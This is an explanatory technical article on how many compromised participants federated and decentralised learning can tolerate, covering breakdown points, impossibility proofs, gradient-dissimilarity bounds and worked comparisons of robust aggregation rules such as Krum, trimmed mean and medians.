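# How many honest participants a shared model needs: thresholds for compromised nodes in federated and decentralised learning

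## Shared models, compromised participants and what a threshold says

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and never pool. In the definition given in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a central server coordinates the training. Phone keyboards learn to predict the next word this way, and groups of hospitals use it because data-protection rules stop them from gathering patient records in one place. Decentralised learning has no central server, and the machines pass models directly to one another. In both, the shared model depends on messages from machines that no single party controls. Some of these machines may be faulty, and an attacker may control others, so it matters how many can fail before the shared model does. Published answers differ widely, partly because they rest on different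 assumptions and partly because they define failure differently.

### How many machines train one model

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of error. Each participant (one machine that contributes to the shared model) can use its own data to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of a change to the parameters. The gradient points towards higher loss, so a training step subtracts it.

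In each round of federated learning, the server picks a group of available participants and sends them the current parameters. Each participant computes an update on its local data and returns it. The server combines the updates, normally by averaging them, changes the model and starts again. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) starts from the simplest version, in which the new parameters are x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ). Here x is the old parameters, γ is the step size and V₁ to Vₙ are the participants' gradients. F is the aggregation rule, the formula that combines the gradients into one update. Most of the research on thresholds concerns the choice of F.

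The number of participants varies widely. Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices as the typical size of a round on mobile phones, drawn from a population of at least a million, and 2 to 100 participants when the members are organisations. A system that Google used for its phone keyboard ran 3,000 rounds in 38 days with 6,500 phones in each, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Google has since built a successor in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing gradients, and secure server-side hardware does the training.

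Participants can train without a server by gossip. Each keeps its own copy of the model, and in every round it takes a training step on its own data and then mixes its parameters with those of its neighbours in the network. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, write the mixing step as x_i − η Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j). Participant i moves its model x_i part of the way towards each neighbour's model x_j, where w_ij is the weight of the link and η is the step size. Suppose a participant holds the value 1, its three neighbours hold 2, 3 and 6, and each link moves it a quarter of the distance. It ends at 3, the average of the four values. In a connected network of honest participants, repeated mixing brings every copy towards the average of all the starting values, although no participant receives all of them.

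### The Byzantine participant

A faulty machine might crash, send stale numbers, train on mislabelled data or follow an attacker's orders. Computer scientists usually cover all these cases by assuming the worst, a Byzantine participant that may send any message. The name comes from a problem from the early 1980s about generals who must agree to attack or retreat although some of them are traitors. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) recounts the early result for that problem, that agreement is possible as long as more than two thirds of the machines are uncompromised.

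The assumption is just as harsh in machine learning. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine participants know the aggregation rule and every message the honest participants send, and that they can work together. An attacker gains little by staying silent in their model, because the server replaces a missing message with zero. Gaucher and colleagues also let Byzantine participants in a gossip network send different values to different neighbours.

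Few real faults are as damaging as the worst case, but designers assume the worst because a guarantee against every possible message also holds against every milder fault. *Garfield* (2020), which presents a software library for this kind of training, uses "Byzantine" for software bugs, hardware defects, corrupted data, lost messages and deliberate attacks alike. Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, adds a practical reason: the trusted parts of a system often cannot predict what the faulty parts will do. The resulting threshold can be pessimistic, since a system may survive many more broken machines than it allows for if those machines fail in milder ways. Avent and colleagues leave open what share of compromised devices it is reasonable to expect.

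### Why averaging has a threshold of zero

Let n be the number of participants and f the number compromised, so the honest share is (n − f)/n. The server does not know which participants are compromised. Usually the designer sets an upper limit on f and picks a rule that can tolerate that many. A threshold is the share of compromised participants above which a stated guarantee fails. One can also state it as the honest share the guarantee requires, since "fewer than half compromised" and "more than half honest" are the same condition.

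The threshold for plain averaging is zero. Take ten participants and a model with a single parameter. Nine honest participants send the gradient 1, and one compromised participant sends −109. The sum is 9 − 109 = −100, so the mean is −10. The server moves the parameter in the wrong direction, ten times as far as the honest gradients would have moved it in the right one. If the compromised participant had sent −9 instead, the mean would have been 0, and the model would have stopped learning without any large movement to alert the engineers.

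The rogue can produce any mean U by sending 10U − 9. Adding honest participants does not prevent this. With 999 of them and one rogue, the rogue drags the mean to −10 by sending −10,999 instead of −109. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine participant who knows the other messages can choose the outcome of any rule that multiplies each message by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. The server could prevent this by giving the rogue a weight of zero, but it would have to know which participant was the rogue.

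The median of the same ten numbers is 1 whatever the rogue sends, because the two middle values are both 1. Statisticians measure this kind of robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of compromised values that can make the error arbitrarily large. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the breakdown point as 1/n for the mean and 1/2 for the median. One bad value in ten can therefore ruin the mean, but it takes five to ruin the median.

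A high breakdown point does not by itself make a rule useful. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the example of a server that ignores every message and always outputs zero. No attacker can influence it, but it learns nothing. Davies and Gather make the same point mathematically. Their ceiling of one half applies to rules whose output shifts by the same amount as the inputs when all the inputs shift equally. Without that requirement, a breakdown point of 1 is easy to reach. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if the rule is also required to work when nobody attacks.

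It also matters whether the compromised share is measured by participants or by data, because servers often give participants with more data more weight. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, studied this weighting in small groups of hospitals. In a set of skin images from six medical centres, one centre holds 53.4% of the training data. By head count it is well below half, but if the server weights the median by data, that centre determines the result alone, even when it is honest, and the rule collapses if it attacks. Small groups may also have too few participants for some rules. Krum, which picks the message closest to its nearest neighbours, needs at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers, so four hospitals cannot use it against even one compromised participant.

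The count is more complicated when only some participants take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes the compromised share of the whole population from the share in a given round. Suppose an attacker controls 20% of a very large population and the server draws ten participants at random. By a binomial calculation, half or more of the ten will be compromised in about 3% of rounds. With a hundred participants a round, the chance that half or more are compromised is below one in a billion. Later honest rounds may repair the damage from a bad one, so the paper also distinguishes violating a robustness condition from failing to learn.

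### Three ways to block a shared model

The rogue participant in the averaging example made the error unbounded, which is the most drastic kind of damage. A breakdown point measures protection against this kind of damage. If the compromised share stays below the breakdown point, the attacker cannot push the result arbitrarily far, though the result may still be wrong.

The size of the error depends on how much the honest participants differ. Suppose four of them send 0, 0, 2 and 2, because their data differ, and one rogue sends 2. The honest average is 1, but the median of all five messages is 2. Inspecting the messages cannot reveal the rogue, because two honest participants sent the same value. The resulting error persists however long training runs. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines success as finding a model at which the squared norm of the gradient of the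 honest participants' average loss is at most some number ε. When half or more of the participants are Byzantine, no ε can be guaranteed in general. Below half, ε is still at least proportional to (f/n) · G², where f/n is the compromised share and G limits how far the honest gradients spread around their average. A system can therefore be well below the threshold for unbounded error and still produce a poor model if its participants' data differ enough.

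The goal in that definition covers only honest participants because, as Liu explains, the others may never learn anything true about a faulty participant's data, so the model cannot be required to fit it. But even an average over honest participants can hide a third kind of damage, in which the attacker holds some of them back while others succeed. Liu reports a result by Su and Vaidya that, for problems with a single parameter, no method can always minimise the plain average of the honest participants' losses. In general, the best a method can do is minimise a weighted average in which some honest participants may count for almost nothing. With ten participants, two of them compromised, only six of the eight honest ones are guaranteed a meaningful weight.

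Such selective harm is easier to picture with gossip, because each participant ends up with its own model. Gaucher and colleagues call a method robust if mixing brings the honest models closer, on average, to the honest mean. That average can improve while one badly placed participant gets worse. Avent and colleagues mention an attack that deliberately lowers accuracy for everyone except a small subset of participants. The defence can also do some of the harm by itself. In Malkani's experiments, robust rules that ignored data volume gave less weight to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In a heart-disease data set, that was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the training data; in the breast-cancer and skin-image sets, larger institutions tended to lose influence.

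A single threshold is seldom enough to answer all of these questions. A breakdown point determines whether the error can become unbounded, and a convergence proof usually also limits the residual error. Neither shows that every honest participant gets a useful model.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The attacks described so far lower the model's general quality for some or all participants. Avent and colleagues call an attack untargeted if it aims to reduce the model's overall accuracy, and they treat the Byzantine participant as the worst case. A targeted attack, or backdoor, changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. In their example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The finished model classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but anyone can make it label a green car as a bird by adding the mark to the picture.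 Some backdoors need no mark, because the attacker teaches the model to label every green car as a bird.

Most thresholds concern untargeted attacks because the proofs bound the loss averaged over the honest participants' data. If a backdoor affects one input in 10,000, a model that gets every such input wrong loses a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, far too little to violate a typical bound. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker with 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor although the server was screening for anomalies, and another in which one poisoned contribution could be enough. Both attacks needed far fewer than half of the participants, but they don't contradict the theorems, which bound only the average loss.

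The line between targeted and untargeted attacks is blurred. An attack on one feature of the data becomes untargeted if every input has that feature, and an attack that affects all but a few participants begins to look targeted.

### Four assumptions that move the number

The first factor is how similar the honest participants' data are, because similarity lets a server recognise a strange message. If all honest gradients are identical, G is zero and the residual error can fall to zero under any suitable rule, provided fewer than half the participants are compromised. As the data diverge, an attacker's messages become harder to distinguish from honest outliers.

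The share of compromised participants that training can tolerate also depends on the network. A server receives one message from each participant, so a compromised participant cannot send conflicting messages in the same round. In a gossip network it can, and Gaucher and colleagues note that the ceiling falls to one third even when every participant is linked to every other. In sparser networks, the positions of compromised participants matter as well as their number. If two groups of honest participants are connected only through one compromised participant, it can cut them off from each other completely, however large they are. Gaucher and colleagues therefore measure the weight of compromised neighbours around each honest participant and compare it with how well the honest participants are connected among themselves.

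Thresholds also depend on what the attacker can do, including whether compromised participants can collude. Blanchard and colleagues found that if the server picks the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, it can withstand one Byzantine participant but not two. Suppose eight honest participants send 1, one rogue sends −98 and a second rogue sends −10. The −98 pulls the mean of all ten messages to −10, so the second rogue's message has the smallest sum of squared distances (8,712, against 9,922 for an honest message) and the server selects it. An attacker who can corrupt training data but must then compute the gradient honestly has much less freedom, so the threshold may be higher.

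Finally, someone may be able to check the messages from outside. Avent and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that an update has certain properties, or phones whose hardware certifies that they computed it correctly. Google's newer system was designed for privacy but has a related effect. Its server-side hardware computes the gradients, so a compromised phone can upload false data but can no longer invent a gradient. A server with its own trusted test data can go further by testing each update before accepting it. Honest participants then no longer need to outnumber the others, because the server judges updates against its own data instead of relying on the majority.

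## Proofs that too few honest participants cannot succeed

An impossibility proof covers every possible algorithm. Most impossibility proofs about compromised participants use the same argument. The researcher constructs two scenarios in which the server receives identical messages but different participants are honest. The server therefore has to give the same answer in both scenarios. If the right answers are far apart, it must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

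### Why one half is a ceiling

In a simple example, 100 participants train a model with a single parameter. Fifty report data for which the best value of the parameter is 0, and the other fifty report data for which the best value is z, a number far from 0. In scenario A, the fifty who report 0 are honest and the rest have made up their data, so the right answer is 0. In scenario B it is the other way round, and the right answer is z.

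The hundred reports don't show which scenario is real. If the server answers 0, it is wrong by z in scenario B. The safest answer is the midpoint, which is wrong by z/2 in both scenarios. An attacker can make z as large as it likes, so the error has no upper limit. With z = 1,000, even the safest answer is wrong by 500.

This holds even if the server is trusted, has unlimited computing power and holds every participant's complete loss function. More rounds of training don't help, because the compromised participants can follow the training procedure perfectly on their made-up data and never contradict themselves. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove the result with only two participants, one of them compromised. They state it for deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, but choosing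 at random would not help. No single answer is closer than z/2 to both 0 and z, so in at least one scenario a random answer misses by z/2 or more at least half of the time.

The argument also works when more than half of the participants are compromised, since the attackers can then imitate an entire second group of honest participants. When fewer than half are compromised, this simple form of the argument fails because any two candidate groups of honest participants must overlap. If f of n participants are compromised, each candidate group has n − f members, so two groups share at least n − 2f participants, who are honest in both scenarios. With 100 participants, this minimum overlap is 80 when f = 10, 20 when f = 40, two when f = 49 and zero when f = 50.

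### When the overlap is enough

Honest participants can determine the right model only if their data contain enough information. Liu and colleagues call an algorithm exactly fault-tolerant if it always finds a model that minimises the honest participants' total loss. They build on Gupta and Vaidya's earlier proof that, with n participants of whom up to f are compromised, exact fault tolerance is possible if and only if the participants' losses have a property called 2f-redundancy. This means that within any group of n − f honest participants, every subgroup of at least n − 2f has the same best model as the whole group. With n = 100 and f = 10, any 80 of the 90 honest participants must have the same best model as all 90. The number is 2f rather than f because the server loses the data of f compromised participants and may also be unable to rely on the data of f honest ones.

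A small example shows why redundancy is necessary. Five participants, at most one of them compromised, each report a preferred value for a parameter, and the best model for any group is the average of its members' values. Four of them report 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average to 1. The three zeros alone average to 0, so redundancy fails by a distance of 1. The fifth participant reports −4. If that report is false, the right answer is 1. If the 4 is false, the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and −4, and the right answer is −1. The server cannot tell which report is false, so it can do no better than answer 0, which is wrong by 1 in either case.

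Liu and colleagues give an algorithm to show that redundancy is also sufficient. Every participant sends its whole loss function to the server. The server lists all groups of n − f participants and finds the best model for each. It then measures the gap between that model and the best model of every subgroup of n − 2f participants, and outputs the best model of the group whose largest gap is smallest. Under exact redundancy, the honest group has a largest gap of zero, so the chosen group must too. The chosen group may include compromised participants, but it shares at least n − 2f members with the honest group, so the two groups have the same best model.

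The purpose of this algorithm is to prove that, with redundant data, a system can in principle tolerate any number of compromised participants below half the total. It is impractical for large systems because with n = 100 and f = 10 there are about 17 trillion groups, each with nearly 6 trillion subgroups.

Liu and colleagues point out that data are exactly redundant if all participants draw from the same distribution and the loss is an average over that distribution. In practice, participants' distributions usually differ and measurements contain noise, so they also prove a version for approximate redundancy. Suppose the best model for a subgroup can differ from the best model for its group by up to ε. Then no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than ε, and the exhaustive algorithm guarantees an error of at most 2ε, which is within a factor of two of the best possible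 guarantee.

They also calculated ε for a small regression problem with six participants, one of them compromised. Without noise, any four participants would have determined both parameters exactly. With noise, ε was 0.089. When the compromised participant sent its gradient with the sign reversed, two practical aggregation rules produced models 0.024 and 0.017 away from the best honest model. Both errors are below 0.089 because the limit applies to the worst attack, and reversing a gradient is fairly crude.

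### A threshold that depends on how data differ

Redundancy gives no threshold other than one half, and it is hard to check, since it concerns every subgroup. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, instead describe the differences between honest participants with two numbers, G and B. Let gᵢ be the gradient of honest participant i, and let ḡ be the average of the honest gradients. The honest participants satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible setting of the model's parameters,

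average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖².

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients. At the best model, ḡ is zero, so only G limits the spread there. Further away, ḡ grows, and B determines how much the spread may grow with it.

Earlier work mostly set B to zero and assumed that one fixed G bounded the spread at every parameter value. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression. Suppose half of the honest participants have the loss x²/2, where x is the parameter. The other half have data that contain no information about x, so their loss is flat. The gradients are x and 0, so their average ḡ is x/2 and their spread is x²/4. The spread exceeds any fixed G² once x is large enough, but it always equals ḡ², so G = 0 and B = 1 describe it exactly.

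Their theorem has two parts. First, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

With B = 0 this is the familiar one half. With B² = 2 it is one quarter, so fewer than 25 participants in 100 may be compromised. Second, below that breakdown point the honest participants' average loss can still end up above its minimum by at least

(1/8μ) · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. The curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, a similar floor applies to the squared length of the gradient, with 1/4 in place of 1/8μ.

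The factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) grows slowly at first and then very fast. For n = 100 it takes these values:

| Compromised participants | Factor if B = 0 | Factor if B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 6 |
| 25 | 0.50 | no guarantee |
| 40 | 2 | no guarantee |
| 49 | 24.5 | no guarantee |

With B² = 2, increasing the number of compromised participants from 10 to 24 multiplies the unavoidable error by 36, from 1/6 to 6. A system designed to operate just under the breakdown point would therefore have a guarantee of little value. Allouah and colleagues also show that a robust form of gradient descent reaches an error of the same order, so the lower bound is tight up to a constant factor.

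### The three groups behind the proof

The proof again uses two scenarios, but now the honest groups overlap. Allouah and colleagues divide the participants into three groups with quadratic losses:

- The z-group has f members, each with the loss (α/2)(x − z)². Their best model is z.
- The flat group has n − 2f members, each with the loss x²/2K. If K is large, their loss hardly changes with x.
- The zero group has f members, each with the loss (α/2)x². Their best model is 0.

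The zero group is compromised in scenario A, and the z-group is compromised in scenario B. The flat group is honest in both. If f is below n/3, the flat group is larger than either of the others, but its data contain too little information about x to reveal which of them is honest. The best model for the honest participants is therefore close to z in scenario A and exactly 0 in scenario B.

The honest participants must satisfy the limits set by G and B in both scenarios, which restricts where the attacker can place z. The breakdown point comes from these limits. Suppose that n = 100, f = 25 and the flat group is completely flat. In scenario A there are 75 honest participants. A third of them have some gradient g, and the rest have a gradient of 0. The average is g/3 and the spread is 2g²/9, twice the squared average. This is exactly what B² = 2 allows, however far away z is, so the server's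 error is unlimited.

With f = 24, the z-group makes up 24 of the 76 honest participants. If the other 52, the middle group, were completely flat, the spread would be 52/24 ≈ 2.17 times the squared average, above the limit of B² = 2. The middle group must therefore have some curvature, which pulls the two right answers closer together. With μ = G = 1, the proof gives the middle group a curvature of 1/13 and puts z at about 2.6. The right answers are then about 2.45 in scenario A and 0 in scenario B. The midpoint misses both by about 1.22, which raises the loss by 0.75, the same as the formula's value of 6/8.

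In general, a completely flat middle group produces a spread of (n − 2f)/f times the squared average. This ratio falls to B² exactly when f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²).

In the regression example, where half of the honest participants had flat losses and B was 1, the formula gives a breakdown point of one third, and redundancy fails beyond the same threshold. With 32 of 100 participants compromised, 34 of the 68 honest ones have flat losses, so any 36 honest participants (n − 2f) include at least two with information about x, and redundancy holds. With 34 compromised, 33 of the 66 honest participants have flat losses, so a subgroup of 32 may contain only these, and redundancy fails.

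Allouah and colleagues suggest that their breakdown point explains why, in their own experiment, several robust rules failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine.

### Why a calculated threshold is usually too low

To use the formula, an engineer needs a value for B. If every honest loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), Allouah and colleagues prove that one can always take

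B² = 2Lmax/μ − 1.

Lmax is the greatest curvature of any honest participant's loss, and μ is again the smallest curvature of the average loss. The spread of the gradients equals their average squared length minus the squared length of their average. Each gradient is the sum of its value at the best model and its change from that value, so its squared length is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths of these two parts. Convexity limits the average squared length of the change to Lmax/μ times ‖ḡ‖². Doubling that limit and subtracting ‖ḡ‖² gives the formula, with the values at the best model included in G².

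Putting this B² into the breakdown point gives 1/(1 + 2Lmax/μ). This is at most one third, because Lmax is never smaller than μ. It falls to just under 5% of participants when Lmax is ten times μ, and to about 0.5% when Lmax is 100 times μ.

These figures are alarming, but they do not show that training fails above them. The formula gives an upper limit on B², so it gives a lower limit on the breakdown point. The real B may be much smaller:

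- If all honest losses have the same curvature and differ only in their best models, the gradients differ by constants. B is then 0 and the breakdown point is one half, but the formula gives one third.
- In the regression example the true B² is 1. Lmax is 1 and μ is 1/2, so the formula gives 3, and the calculated threshold is 20% instead of 33%.
- Lmax depends on the single steepest participant, and μ on the flattest direction of the average. A problem can be steep in one direction and flat in another for every participant alike, which makes the ratio large although the participants hardly differ.

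*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) addresses the last of these problems by proving that B² = 2Δ²/μ² also works for convex losses, where Δ is the largest difference in curvature between any two honest participants. If Lmax is 100 times μ but Δ is half of μ, B² is at most 0.5 and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 40%. The new formula isn't always better. In the regression example it gives B² = 8 and a threshold of 10%, so it makes sense to calculate both and use the smaller B². The paper also quotes a slightly tighter version of the older formula, 2(Lmax/μ − 1), which correctly gives zero when all the curvatures are equal.

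The regression problem with six participants shows that such thresholds can be conservative. Liu and colleagues analyse a rule that discards the f longest gradients, and their guarantee requires the compromised share to be below the same expression, 1/(1 + 2Lmax/μ), which is about 15% for their problem. One compromised participant in six is nearly 17%, so the guarantee did not apply, but the rule still produced a model within 0.024 of the best honest model.

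There is usually no formula to apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Even for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues had to approximate G and B with a heuristic. The expression 1/(2 + B²) therefore explains why differing data lower the threshold, but engineers can seldom use it to find the threshold in advance.

### What the proofs assume

The theorem shows that no algorithm can cope with every problem that has a given G and B. One bad problem is enough to prove this, and the one used here is rather special because most of the honest participants may have almost no information about the parameter in dispute. A hospital network could come close to this if only a few of its members treated a certain disease. In a network whose members all see similar patients, a larger compromised share may do no harm, even with the same G and B.

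The proofs hold even if compromised participants only behave like honest participants with different data. In proving that redundancy is necessary, Liu and colleagues let the server see every loss function and make the attackers fix theirs in advance. The limits therefore also apply to attackers who can only corrupt training data, provided they can choose the data freely. Checking whether each gradient was computed correctly would not detect these attackers.

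The choice of G and B also matters, because more than one pair can describe the same problem. Suppose the server in the regression example knows that x lies between −10 and 10. The spread is then never more than 25, so G = 5 and B = 0 also describe the problem. The breakdown point rises from one third to one half with the same participants, but G rises from 0 to 5. The server has ruled out unlimited errors by restricting its search to this range, but the error can still be as large as 20, which may make the result useless.

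All these proofs also assume that the server does not know who is honest. One trusted participant can remove some of the ambiguity, but only if their data contains information about the point in dispute. If the server knows that somebody who reported 0 is honest, and that all honest participants agree, it can solve the problem with 50 participants on each side. A trusted member of the flat group would not help, because that participant is honest in both scenarios.

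Gaucher and colleagues study a server that has a small data set of its own or the loss function of a trusted participant. The server uses this information to approximate the overall loss and finish training in fewer rounds. Their guarantee still requires that B² · f/(n − 2f) stay below a constant, which keeps the compromised share below one half. To tolerate a compromised share above one half, the server must also use this information to judge the other participants' updates.

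### Tighter limits from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have tightened the error floor more than they have changed the breakdown point. Gaucher and colleagues still take 1/(2 + B²) as the ceiling on f/n, but their analysis explains it another way, using the robustness coefficient κ. This is the worst-case squared error of an aggregation rule divided by the spread of the honest messages. Under (G,B)-dissimilarity, the squared error in each update is at most κG² + κB²‖ḡ‖². Once κB² reaches 1, the error can be as large as the honest gradient, so an attacker may be able to cancel it. The smallest κ that any rule can have is f/(n − 2f), and with that value κB² reaches 1 exactly when f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²).

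Random noise adds another difficulty because participants usually estimate each gradient from a small sample of their data, so even honest participants with identical data send different messages. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the error that shrinks with more computation from the error that remains regardless, and prove lower bounds on both. They assume B = 0, so their results don't show how B lowers the threshold.

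Without attackers, a larger group trains faster because averaging cancels noise. With attackers, part of the required computation depends on the compromised share and does not shrink as the group grows. If 10% of 1,000 participants are compromised and the rule's robustness coefficient is 1 in the paper's notation, this part is about 90 times as large as the part that averaging reduces, ignoring constants. Recruiting more participants therefore brings little benefit unless the compromised share falls.

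Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, allow for both noise and a non-zero B. They prove that noise leaves a permanent error in the plain form of robust training, in which the server uses only the latest gradients. If each participant instead sends a running average of its recent gradients (momentum), that error disappears in the long run. The error caused by differing data remains, because a participant with unusual data sends unusual gradients in every round, and averaging over time does not remove the difference.

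For that remaining error they prove a floor proportional to κG²/(1 − κB²). With the best possible κ, this matches the floor that Allouah and colleagues found, but most real rules have a larger κ, which makes the new floor higher. For n = 100, f = 10 and B² = 2, as before, the best possible κ is 0.125, which gives the same factor of 1/6. Doubling κ to 0.25 raises the factor to 1/2, which triples the floor.

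This floor has a narrower meaning than the earlier one. Ruan and colleagues construct an aggregation rule that makes the largest error its κ permits, in a harmful direction, at every step, rather than using two indistinguishable scenarios. Their construction shows that κ alone cannot guarantee an error below the floor. Another rule with the same κ, such as a median or a trimmed mean, may make smaller errors or make them in directions that partly cancel. Ruan and colleagues leave open whether the floor extends to a broader range of robust methods.

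## Proofs that an algorithm reaches the threshold

A proof that training can work despite a given share of compromised participants has to specify an algorithm and bound its error under every possible attack. Most of these proofs have two stages. The first bounds how far one aggregated update can be from the average of the honest gradients. The second shows that training still works if the server's update is off by that much in every round.

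### Measuring a rule by its worst case

The first stage uses the robustness coefficient κ, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule F is (f,κ)-robust if, for any n messages and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · average over S of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average of the messages in S. The inequality has to hold for every group of that size because the server does not know which group is the honest one. The right side contains the spread of the group, so the rule may make larger errors when honest participants disagree more. If they all send the same message, the rule has to return exactly that message.

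This last requirement sets a lower bound on κ. Suppose eight of ten participants send 0, two send 1, and up to two may be compromised. The eight 0s may be the honest group, and they have no spread, so the rule must output 0. But the honest group may instead be both 1s and six of the 0s, with an average of 0.25 and a spread of 0.1875. The squared error is then 0.0625, a third of the spread, so κ must be at least 1/3. The same argument for any n and f gives the bound mentioned earlier, κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

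### The rules on one set of numbers

To compare the main rules, suppose ten participants train a model with one parameter and two of them are compromised. Four honest participants send 0 and four send 12, so the honest average is 6 and the variance is 36. The two compromised participants can send 0, as half of the honest ones do, or an extreme value such as 1,200.

The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. If the rogues send 0, the rule keeps four 0s and two 12s, which average 4. If they send 1,200, it drops both of their values and two of the 0s, and the rest average 8. Both results are 2 away from the honest average of 6.

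The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. It gives 0 if the rogues send 0 and 12 if they send 1,200, because two extra values at one end can move the middle from one group to the other. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages. The two medians are the same with one parameter but can differ with several. For the three messages (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), which lies outside the triangle they form, while the geometric median is the triangle's centre.

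Krum scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f nearest messages (counting itself), and outputs the message with the lowest score. If the rogues send 0, the eight nearest messages to any 0 are six 0s and two 12s, for a score of 2 × 144 = 288. A 12 has four 12s and four 0s nearest to it and scores 576. Krum therefore outputs 0. If the rogues send 1,200, all the honest messages tie at 576 and Krum outputs either 0 or 12. It can never output 6, because it only outputs messages it received and nobody sent 6. This version works whenever fewer than half of the participants are compromised. The requirement of 2f + 3 participants mentioned earlier applies to the original version, which leaves out the f + 2 most distant messages.

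MultiKrum computes the same scores but averages the m messages with the lowest scores. With m = 8, it averages six 0s and two 12s in the first case, which gives 3. In the second case, it averages only the eight honest messages, which gives 6.

Clipping starts from a guess and measures how far each message is from it. It shortens every difference longer than some limit, moves the guess by the combined differences, and repeats until the guess settles. In a version that Gaucher and colleagues analyse, the limit is the 2f-th largest distance, which here is the fourth largest. The guess settles at 4.8 if the rogues send 0 and at 8 if they send 1,200.

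Nearest-neighbour mixing, also from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each message with the average of its n − f nearest messages, again counting itself. The server then applies another rule, such as the median, to these averages. If the rogues send 0, every 0 becomes 3 and every 12 becomes 6. If they send 1,200, every honest message becomes 6 and the rogues' messages become 306.

| Rule | Rogues send 0 | Rogues send 1,200 |
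|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.8 | 244.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | 8 |
| Median | 0 | 12 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 or 12 |
| MultiKrum (m = 8) | 3 | 6 |
| Clipping | 4.8 | 8 |
| Mixing, then median | 3 | 6 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 4 | 6 |
| Honest average | 6 | 6 |

When the rogues send 0, the plain mean is as close to 6 as any of the robust rules. The robust rules are better only in how they handle extreme values, and some of them discard honest information to do it. The example also shows that with ten participants and two rogues, neither the median nor Krum can have a κ below 1, because both can miss by 6, and 6² equals the spread of 36.

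### Proven coefficients

An example can only show that κ is at least a certain size, whereas an upper limit has to hold for every possible set of messages. The table gives the upper limits that researchers have proved.

| Rule | Upper limit on κ | n = 10, f = 2 | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 2f/(n − 3f) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.67 | 0.84 |
| MultiKrum (m = n − f) | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 4.43 | 2.62 |
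| Either median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.11 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 7.77 | 6.56 |
| Floor for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 0.125 |

The limits for clipping and the trimmed mean shrink towards zero as the compromised share shrinks, as the floor does, but the limits for the medians and Krum do not. With 1% of participants compromised, the limit is about 0.06 for the trimmed mean, about 4 for either median and about 6 for Krum. This is partly because a median can differ from the average even when everyone is honest. For example, if most hospitals send small gradients and a few send large ones, the median stays close to the small ones.

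The figures for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They point out that a rule that satisfies (f,κ)-robustness with κ = 3 also satisfies it with κ = 5, so they define κ* as the smallest value that works for a given rule. This equals the largest possible ratio of squared error to spread over all messages and all groups of n − f. Every proven κ is an upper limit on κ*, and every worked example gives a lower limit.

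Allouah and colleagues described their analysis as tight, but Bareilles and colleagues improve both of its limits on κ* for Krum. With ten participants, two of them compromised, the range narrows from between 0.33 and 8 to between 1 and 7.77. The new lower limit comes from the example above, in which the honest participants split into two equal camps and the compromised participants join one of them.

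Their other result is the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Engineers had preferred it to Krum for years because it performed better in tests, although nobody had proved any limit on its error. For the same ten participants, its κ* lies between 1.33 and 4.43 if it averages eight messages. The proven upper limit is lower than Krum's only if MultiKrum averages at least five messages, so averaging fewer has no proven benefit here.

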